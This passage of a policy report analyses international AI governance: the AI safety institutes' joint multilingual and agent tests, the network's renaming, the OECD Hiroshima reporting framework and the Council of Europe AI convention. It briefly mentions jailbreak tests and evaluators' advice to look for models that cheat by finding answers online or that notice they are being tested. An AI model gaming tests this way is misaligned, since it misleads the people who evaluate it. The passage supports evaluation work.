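| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | All except the US |

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

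The gap was wider on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The US scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The difference came from prompting, not a bug. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, but if a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the US test and failed the other two.

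The language exercise also involved differences in law and culture. Singapore tested two models with requests involving privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model judged the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked its judgements. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking. On average, the human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

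The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer in which a model gave a warning and then harmful help. Tests of lawful behaviour also have to specify which country's law applies. Canadian staff who checked the Cantonese answers found that a request involving T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

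Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed in advance on the instructions they would give the model for the hacking tasks. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster.

The hardest exercise to judge tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and the UK led on hacking. One model passed about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the other about 23%, though an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or doing it badly. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, warn that with 156 tasks per language, small differences mean little.

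The human testers could disagree about the same run. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark it "not applicable". They also had to decide whether an agent that sends personal data to a doctor has leaked it. One AI judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language, and both were usually more lenient. In one task, the testers told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

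The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, part of a project on reproducible results, and varied the settings one at a time. Most changes made little difference, and the choice of test mattered far more than any setting. One model did worse at high "temperature", which makes output more random. The full report by Seah and colleagues identifies it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, calls it Model F. The full report is probably right, since Seah and colleagues also explain that Model F was less sensitive to temperature because other settings already limited how random its output could be.

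The US had helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the agent exercise. The testers still used American software to run some of the hacking tasks.

### The network without "safety"

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, and on 9 December the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

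The announcement doesn't explain why the new name drops "safety". One likely reason is that the British institute, one of the best-known members, had already replaced the word with "security" in its own name, and the American one, also among the best known, had removed it. The new name may also have made it easier for the US to stay in the network. The US declined to back the 2026 Safety Report and voted against appointing the UN Panel, but it remains a member.

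The change was smaller in practice than it sounds, because the joint tests had been about measurement from the start. But the stated purpose of testing has shifted from understanding and reducing risks, which the founders had emphasized, to building trust so that businesses and governments would adopt AI, which is how members mostly presented it by 2026. The research agenda on AI-generated content, prominent in San Francisco, does not appear in the network's 2026 guidance.

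The UK also became Network Coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the job as turning what members have learned into written guidance, which is a narrower role than running an organisation.

### What the members agreed on in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions. In July they published a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), under the initials of the network's new name. The guide is for "third-party evaluators", organisations that test other companies' models on behalf of businesses and governments. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers.

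The members agreed on a good deal of practical advice:

- Testers should decide what they are measuring, and why, before they choose a test.
- They should mark every model's answers by the same criteria. Instructions may differ between models if the aim is to find out the best each can do.
- They should tune their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the questions go to tuning and 20–30% to the final result.
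- They should compare an AI judge's marks with people's marks on a representative sample.
- They should keep full records, including which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services.
- They should look for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online, and report any sign that a model has noticed the test.

Much of this advice matches problems in the joint exercises. The advice on instructions, for instance, explains the SQuAD 2.0 gap, because the American team had measured something closer to the model's best performance than the British team had.

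NAAIMES left open which checks a tester with little money should prioritize, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Its members also do not know how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model does not mention it. In February they had also been unable to settle how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it, or whether testers should use "risk models", meaning theories of how a measured ability could lead to real harm.

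Some members then gave answers that represent only their own institutes' views. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems and France's about working with limited resources. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as data on chemical, biological or cyber threats.

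The guide also omits agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. Members have therefore agreed on how to produce a score in the simplest kind of test, but have not yet tried to agree on what score should worry a government. They plan to work on agents next.

### A network of regulators

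Regulators often cooperate without a treaty. Officials who supervise the same industry in different countries agree on common standards, then apply them at home using their existing legal powers. The usual example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of a group of rich countries founded in 1974. Its decisions have no legal force, but its 1988 accord, which set a bank's minimum capital at 8% of its risk-weighted assets, became the basis of banking rules in more than 100 countries.

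Such a network needs members who can enforce rules, and the EU is the clearest example among the ten. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them.

The other institutes have no such powers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that no US federal law or regulation applied to large language models as of October 2025. The June 2026 order keeps early access voluntary. Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026, but a ministry enforces it, not the institute. The British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes test and advise.

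The Basel comparison fails on content as well as on powers, because the bank supervisors agreed on minimum standards and the AI institutes have set none. Before the founding meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had suggested a more ambitious goal in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They wanted members to work towards consensus on companies' "safety frameworks", the policies by which developers say they will manage severe risks. Agreement on what those policies must contain would have been much closer to regulation than advice on running tests would be.

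The EU could still give the network's advice some legal weight. NAAIMES points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the AI Office used the guide to decide whether a company's tests were good enough, advice that ten members wrote together would affect companies through the EU, which is one of those members. There is no sign yet that the office uses the guide this way.

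It is unclear whether the other institutes should seek regulatory powers. Companies may give an institute more access to their models if it cannot punish them, and regulators need sound measurements before they can set a limit. But companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop or choose which models to submit.

### The AI Safety Project

Of the four models in the Ho typology, the institute network looks most like the AI Safety Project, a joint laboratory modeled on CERN. The Seoul signatories' mention of "shared technical resources" was also consistent with that model.

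The institutes do joint research. The language exercise had 46 listed contributors and the agent exercise about 70. The institutes divided the work, with Kenyan staff checking answers in Kiswahili and Korean staff testing models of different sizes. They also share tools. Singapore's institute ran its tests on Moonshot and Britain's on Inspect, both software toolkits that outside testers can use.

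The institutes have not pooled any scarce resources. Their researchers stayed in their national institutes, and there is no common computing centre. Anyone can download the models named in the joint tests. Some of the unnamed models in the agent exercise could not be downloaded, but the testers only had to give them tasks and watch what they did.

The network has therefore kept to the part of safety research that, as Ho and colleagues pointed out, needs no special access. Chatham House similarly notes that a proposed CERN-like safety laboratory would need privileged access to the newest models and their training data.

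Individual governments, rather than the network, hold privileged access. The American institute negotiated its own agreements with five companies, and since 2024 it has led a task force on AI and national security that includes the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. Results from national security testing are probably hard to share even with allies, and Canada has also argued for withholding sensitive data. A joint laboratory for the most dangerous risks would have to overcome this reluctance to share. The network has mostly avoided the problem by using public tests.

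### A club of ten

Ho and colleagues warned, in discussing their Governance Organization, that like-minded countries might form clubs. A small group decides more easily, but it may then find it harder to bring in others. They also saw a case for starting small, since the leading AI states might need to act on urgent risks before a wider group could agree.

The AI safety institutes in the network went from a statement of intent to a completed joint test in six months, which seems unlikely with 163 delegations. But the network had the same members in July 2026 as at its founding meeting twenty months earlier.

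Meanwhile, China has been building alternatives. In July 2026 a Chinese research academy launched an international initiative to pool methods and resources for testing AI models, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. China wanted a larger role in AI governance anyway, so these efforts can't simply be blamed on the network. But a Chinese institute with its own partners and methods has less reason to adopt another group's methods.

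The Basel Committee's history suggests that a club can admit new members, but slowly. It admitted China, India and Brazil in 2009, after a global financial crisis and 35 years after it was founded, and they joined a system that others had designed.

Being outside the Institute network is a small disadvantage for now, because its members publish their guidance and much of their test data. The disadvantage would grow if the EU or another large market began to require the network's methods, since companies in China or Brazil would then have to meet standards that their governments did not help write.

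### Fit test verdicts

The Basel Committee stands here for a network of regulators, a light form of the coordination model in the Maas-Villalobos typology.

| Point | Network of regulators | Institute network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Agrees common rules that members enforce at home | Agrees testing methods; sets no rules or limits | Partial |
| Membership | Officials with power over the industry | One regulator and nine other government-backed offices | Partial |
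| Authority | No legal force, but members commit to apply the standards | Members make no commitment to apply the guidance | None |
| Independence | Public officials decide; companies only comment | Government-backed institutes decide; companies join some discussions | Close |
| Resources | Small permanent secretariat | A coordinator and national staff | Partial |

Calling this a partial match is generous, because it depends on counting a common testing method as a step towards common rules. A reader who thinks a network of regulators must coordinate regulation would rate the function "none", which would make the overall verdict "none" too.

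| Point | AI Safety Project | Institute network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Conducts technical research to make AI safer | Conducts joint research on testing methods | Partial |
| Membership | Left open; CERN began with 12 states | Nine countries and the EU | Close |
| Authority | Needs no power over states | Has none | Close |
| Independence | A laboratory with its own staff and agenda | National staff who answer to ten different authorities | Partial |
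| Resources | Shared staff, computing power and access to companies' models | Shared tools and test data only | None |

The network also partly matches the AI Safety Project. The two close ratings are weak evidence of a match, since any small group of states without coercive powers would earn them. The main difference is that the network lacks the Project's resources. To supply them, governments would have to pay for a common laboratory, and companies would have to let it study their models.

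## What do companies disclose under the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework, and who checks it?

Companies can choose to describe how they manage the risks of their AI systems under the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD publishes their reports without checking whether they are true, and the companies are the only source. The institutes in the Institute network, by contrast, run their own tests on models.

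### From a G7 summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. That December, their digital ministers adopted guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. The code lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group.

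The code was voluntary, and at first nobody had a systematic way to find out who followed it. In March 2024 G7 ministers promised in the Trento Declaration to develop one with the OECD's help. Governments limited the scheme to organisations "choosing to implement" the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). It therefore excluded companies that ignored the code from the start.

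Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft that summer, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Washington policy group CAIDP. The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025. It wrote on the first reporting website, *G7 reporting framework*, that the framework had been "informed by leading AI developers", so some of the companies that would answer the questions had helped shape them.

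### What companies must answer, and what they may leave out

The OECD's first questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions under seven themes. Companies answered all but one yes-or-no question in their own words, at any length. In May 2026 the OECD replaced it with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which keeps the themes but relies mostly on tick boxes followed by requests for an explanation.

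| Theme | Questions in 2025 | Questions in 2026 | What companies describe in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 6 | How they classify risks, which tests they run, who outside the company takes part |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | 8 | Safeguards at each stage, copyright, privacy, cybersecurity, controls on AI agents |
| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | 6 | Documents on what systems can do, sources of training data, statistics on use |
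| Governance and incidents | 8 | 5 | Who decides about AI risk, staff training, records of incidents |
| Authenticating content | 2 | 2 | Labels, watermarks and notices that tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Research and investment | 4 | 2 | Work on safety, and on social and environmental effects |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 2 | AI education and projects for public benefit |

The drop from 39 questions to 31 overstates the reduction in reporting work, because many of the new questions have several parts, including five in the one on cybersecurity. The OECD also added subjects that hardly existed in early 2025, such as whether a company can interrupt an AI agent partway through a task and how it monitors agents that interact with one another. Companies now also report whether any national AI safety institute took part in their testing.

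The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. They must file again at least every twelve months, and the OECD may ask for more in between.

Companies can often meet the duty to answer by writing "not applicable". TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, did so for several sections in 2025, saying that it does not deploy advanced AI. In version 2.0 the OECD marks most questions as required, but it also shows which ones it recommends for model developers, companies that build applications on models, and "deployers", the organisations that put AI systems to use.

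Companies can also withhold a lot. The OECD tells them to leave out confidential, proprietary and sensitive information, which is reasonable for a public document. It asks which kinds of test they run and whether they publish the results, but not for the results themselves or how much computing power they use to train a model. A few questions are loosely worded. A single "yes" to question 15 covers both whether a company publishes documentation and whether ordinary readers can understand it. On copyright, a company may tick a box stating that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, which is closer to a legal defence than a safeguard.

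### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public register listed 60 reports from 44 organisations in 11 countries. Published counts of the first round differ (17, 19, 20 and 24) because reports kept arriving after the April 2025 deadline.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Organisations reporting for the first time | 25 | 19 |
| Countries with the most reports | Japan 9, United States 7 | France 10, Japan 8, United States 7 |
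| Best-known model developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The register doesn't name Google, but it has an unnamed American entry for both 2025 and 2026. Bogen and colleagues list Google's report for 2025, and the 2026 entry is almost certainly Google's too.

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not reported in either year, although Mistral, the leading French developer, pledged to. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not reported either. They appear to be ineligible, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation. When Bogen and colleagues wrote, 13 of the 57 countries in the "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process were also ineligible or in doubt, including Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia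 and the United Arab Emirates.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised at the launch to take part. All 13 filed reports in 2025, though Amazon was more than six months late. The record since then is weaker. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report in the register six months later. Amazon and the Japanese group SoftBank were among those without one. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had let more than twelve months pass without filing again.

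The first 24 reports came from 18 large organisations, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten staff. These organisations included cloud providers, telecoms operators, consultants and a Korean private school. The 2026 newcomers are just as varied and include the advertising company Criteo, the legal research service Jus Mundi and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

This breadth is partly deliberate. In its press release, the OECD (2026) describes version 2.0 as reaching beyond large model developers, especially to small and medium-sized firms. Participation also seems to depend on which government is promoting the scheme. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in the first year. If companies report mainly when their own government asks, the number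 of reports could fall once that government stops promoting the scheme.

### What the analyses found

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito), which compared the first 20 submissions theme by theme. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure.

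That headline overstates the evidence. Perset and Fialho Esposito were summarising companies' own reports, so the finding is that many companies say they take such steps. The reports were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reported that the OECD's analysis had found wide variation, partly because the form had so little structure.

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues went further. They read all 24 reports then available, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who designed the framework. The survey drew 110 responses, but the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so it cannot show how common any view is. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

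The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also documented specific models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the others mixed the two or took another approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other web pages. Few gave figures, such as error rates, to show whether a safeguard works, and most did not separate current practices from planned ones.

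Bogen and colleagues suggest that frontier companies, which face intense public scrutiny and have the staff to answer fully, may give less detail and point readers to documents they already manage. Small developers often wrote more directly, though some used the form as advertising.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the study's researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The study's criticisms are sharp, so these ties probably did not soften them much, but readers cannot know what a study without such ties would have added.

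### One question, two answers

The 2025 form opened with a question about how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in detail how the company assesses risk. OpenAI scores its models under an internal policy called the Preparedness Framework. If a model's capabilities rate "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and if they rate "Critical", before developing it any further. OpenAI also sorts risks by type, rates how likely and how serious they are, and compares them with thresholds for what it will accept, reduce or avoid. The report names eight areas of concern, including bias and help with chemical or biological attacks.

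Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic answered most of the other questions the same way. Its report is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's.

A reader of these two answers learns that OpenAI has two named levels of dangerous capability and what each one triggers, but not which company manages risk better. Anthropic may disclose as much or more on its own site, and OpenAI's answer gives no model's score and does not state its thresholds in a form that an outsider could apply.

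Anthropic's answers are also hard to compare over time because they link to a page that has changed since the company filed its report in 2025. The page, *Voluntary Commitments*, now describes how Anthropic complies with SB 53, a California AI law enacted five months after the filing.

The form's only yes-or-no question is whether companies use incident reports to help identify risks. Both companies said yes, as almost any company would.

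Version 2.0 would make the first comparison easier. Both companies could tick boxes to show that they classify risks internally and set extra safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and they would have to describe how they decide that a risk is unreasonable. But a company with one page of definitions could tick the same box as a company with a hundred, so the written explanations would still matter most. Companies can still fill those with links.

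### Who checks the answers

The OECD does not check whether a company's answers are true. Under the rules, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. According to the register, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content. Organisations that file a report and commit to the code may appear under the "HAIP Brand", with their logo on the OECD's website, but the OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

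The OECD may request supporting information, which it does not publish, and may remove an organisation from the brand page for missing the yearly deadline, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its own report. The rules do not explain who would investigate. Since the Secretariat does not assess the substance of reports, a journalist, a former employee or a rival would probably have to find any inaccuracy or inconsistency first.

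Outsiders can hold companies to a stricter standard of disclosure than the Hiroshima framework does. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies on transparency, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI had published a general description of its sources, which would count as an answer under the Hiroshima framework, but the Stanford researchers did not consider it enough.

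Researchers at the University of Tokyo raised the idea of ranking or scoring the Hiroshima reports when they interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese. Bogen and colleagues report that the idea met objections. Some reluctance is understandable, because a ranking would compare a telecoms operator with a frontier laboratory, but companies with weaker practices also have an interest in keeping the reports hard to compare.

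Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what findings. This would not require the OECD to inspect companies itself. In version 2.0 of the framework, the OECD asks companies whether outsiders test their models, but not whether outsiders have checked their reports.

### The least intrusive kind of monitoring

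The Hiroshima framework belongs with self-reporting on Ho and colleagues' scale of monitoring, which runs from self-reporting through reviews like the FATF's to inspection. It is lighter than their example of self-reporting, the Paris climate agreement, which obliges member states to report and has teams of outside experts review what they submit. AI companies have no obligation to report, and the OECD arranges no review. Ho and colleagues also cite proposals for companies to report or register individual training runs, which would tell governments when someone is building a powerful new model. The Hiroshima reports mostly describe how a company works in general.

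A scheme closer to the FATF's would have reviewers question a company's staff, compare its report with its practice and publish a verdict. The OECD has experience with such reviews, since the countries in its Working Group on Bribery review one another's laws and enforcement. It does not review companies this way under the Hiroshima framework, partly because the G7 asked only for a way to monitor voluntary use of the code. OECD reviews normally examine governments, which have agreed to them, and the organisation has no authority over companies. Reviewers would also need to see material that companies treat as trade secrets, and both companies and governments could refuse to take part.

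Neither typology has a separate model for a transparency scheme. Ho and colleagues treat self-reporting as one way to monitor compliance, a function they give to the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Maas and Villalobos sort institutions, while the Hiroshima framework is a tool that an existing institution runs. Both choices are sensible, because many kinds of body, from a regulator to an industry club, can use disclosure, and its effect depends on what the body does with the answers.

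### The case for soft law

The strongest argument for a voluntary scheme is speed. Ministers adopted the code seven months after the Hiroshima summit, and companies published their first answers within three months of the framework's launch. The OECD revised the whole form just over a year later and added questions on AI agents. American companies answered the first form when the United States had no federal law on large language models.

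A voluntary scheme can also attract organisations that a binding one would deter or leave out. Forty-four organisations have taken part, and frontier developers answered the same form as a transport operator and a school. Companies said they valued the internal work of preparing a report, according to feedback in the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* and on the *Reporting Framework* web page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues report that some use it to clarify responsibilities and find gaps. These are the companies' own accounts, and only from those that chose to take part, but they are plausible, because a company that has to write down who can stop a release may discover that nobody has that authority.

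There is less evidence that voluntary reports will become a base for later rules, as supporters also hope. So far, existing rules and standards have mostly influenced the reporting instead. Hersey found that companies emphasised EU legislation as a guide to their own AI governance, and the OECD built version 2.0 partly around existing standards and the commitments companies made at the 2026 summit in New Delhi. The reports could still help lawmakers by showing which practices are already common and therefore easier to require. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts.

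### The case against

The most serious objection is that no one verifies the reports. A careful company and a careless one can submit the same paragraph, and the OECD will publish both. Customers, one of the main intended audiences, then have little reason to reward the careful one. Bogen and colleagues note that this also weakens the incentive to take part, because a company with strong practices cannot easily prove that its practices are better than its competitors'.

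The only penalty in the rules is removal from a web page. A false statement might violate national consumer protection or securities law, but a national regulator would have to bring the case. Companies that don't take part, such as Meta and xAI, face no penalty. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework submitted a report in the first cycle.

Companies also choose which questions to answer well. On privacy, according to Bogen and colleagues, they tended to write that they had policies without explaining what those policies do. The OECD was partly responsible, because many of its questions were easy to answer with a general "yes". In version 2.0, it has tried to fix this with tick-boxes and required explanations. Its next analysis, of reports received by 1 September 2026, should show whether the answers improved.

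The framework also adds to a large number of AI-related standards. Faveri and colleagues point to a collection of more than 1,400 and report that firms are unsure which to follow. The OECD has reduced the burden by letting companies cite standards they already use, but this encourages the short, second-hand answers that make the reports hard to use.

On balance, the framework is useful as a source of information but a poor basis for trust. Most of the leading American developers have been asked the same questions twice, and their answers are public, so others can hold the companies to them. But governments should not cite the framework as proof that developers follow the code. For that, it would need at least the audit statements that Bogen and colleagues suggest, and probably some consequence for companies that don't take part.

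### Fit test verdict

Of the models scholars proposed, the OECD's reporting framework is closest to the Advanced AI Governance Organization, but it matches only that model's function of monitoring compliance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) serves as the precedent because inspection is a much larger step.

| Point | Governance Organization as a monitor | Hiroshima reporting framework | Verdict |
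|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Finds out whether others follow agreed standards | Collects and publishes companies' own accounts | Partial |
| Membership | States, above all those with frontier developers | 44 volunteer organisations in 11 countries; no Meta, xAI or Chinese developers | Partial |
| Authority | Members commit to standards and accept reviews | No duty to take part; delisting is the only sanction | None |
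| Independence | Reviewers stand apart from those under review | An intergovernmental body sets the questions; companies write and approve the answers | Partial |
| Resources | Staff and experts to carry out reviews | Staff to publish and summarise reports; no reviewers | Partial |

The overall verdict is "partial", but this depends on a generous rating for function, which counts self-reporting as monitoring. If only audits, certificates and licences count as monitoring, the function rating becomes "none", and so does the overall verdict.

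## Why is there still no international AI agency that sets binding rules, inspects or enforces?

No international agency sets binding rules for AI developers worldwide, inspects them or punishes them. The main reason is political. An agency would have to examine companies that are mostly American or Chinese, and the United States openly rejects international control of AI. Inspections would also be difficult in practice, because governments have not agreed what inspectors should measure and developers guard their models as secrets.

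The OECD can publish companies' reports about themselves but cannot check them. In 2023 scholars described stronger bodies that would coordinate national rules, enforce limits or respond to emergencies. Governments have come closest to these with a human rights treaty that is not yet in force, an EU regulator with powers over one market, and an agreement between the United States and China to talk about AI incidents. Britain has also proposed an accord among the G20, a group of large economies.

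### Proposals to coordinate national rules

Ho and colleagues left open how their Advanced AI Governance Organization would get states to comply. To encourage compliance, Trager and others proposed certifying countries and having the certified ones put up trade barriers against the rest.

*International AI Institutions* describes a proposal for each state to set up its own regulator. Its supporters thought this would be easier to accept than international inspection, since international staff would see fewer trade secrets. An international organisation could also monitor AI companies for governments that lack the expertise. Chowdhury wanted a more forceful body, funded by companies, that could order them to change a system or stop its use.

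Trade barriers work when the countries that impose them can do without the excluded product. Aviation authorities can close their airspace to an uncertified airline because other airlines will fly the route. If the United States stayed out of an AI certification scheme, members would have to refuse American AI systems that many of their own businesses use. Such a scheme therefore needs the United States, or a group of markets so large that American companies would press Washington to join.

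### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced a legally binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

The Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They include the United States, the UK, the EU, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Signatories do not have to apply the treaty until they ratify it, and only the EU had done so, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

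The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The convention then takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified at the start of December 2026, it would not have bound anyone before April 2027.

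Once in force, the treaty will require governments to ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people whose rights an AI system violates have a remedy. For private companies, each party may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the principles, which the EU will apply through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

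The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company training a dangerous model would therefore mostly fall outside the treaty until the model's release, whereas Ho and colleagues wanted standards for how companies develop such models.

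The treaty creates no agency. The parties will meet in a conference that can discuss problems, exchange information and make recommendations. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty requires independent, well-resourced national bodies to oversee compliance, but each party appoints its own. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate. The treaty provides for no international inspectors, court or fines.

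The convention would also be hard to strengthen. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, and any party can leave with a few months' notice. A country that did not help draft the convention, such as China, can join only by invitation, which requires the consent of all the parties.

The convention would still give courts, parliaments and campaigners in ratifying countries a legal obligation to cite, which none of the five bodies governments have set up since 2023 offers. But a government that ratifies the convention will mostly be checking its own compliance.

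### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree to always keep humans in control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

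Burnham based his call for global action partly on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also cited evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

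The G20 suits the plan because the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil all belong to it. But it is an informal group without a treaty or a permanent secretariat, so a compact would almost certainly be soft law. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for measures including incident reporting and independent safety checks. Independent checks come closest to inspection, but the phrase could mean either an auditor hired by the company or an international team with a right of entry.

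It is doubtful that countries can agree on even a soft compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable. The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks drag on, Britain may also delay regulating AI companies at home.

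### The proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

When Altman and others at OpenAI proposed an AI inspectorate in 2023, they said little about how governments would get there. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out a path in more detail. ("NPT" is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.)

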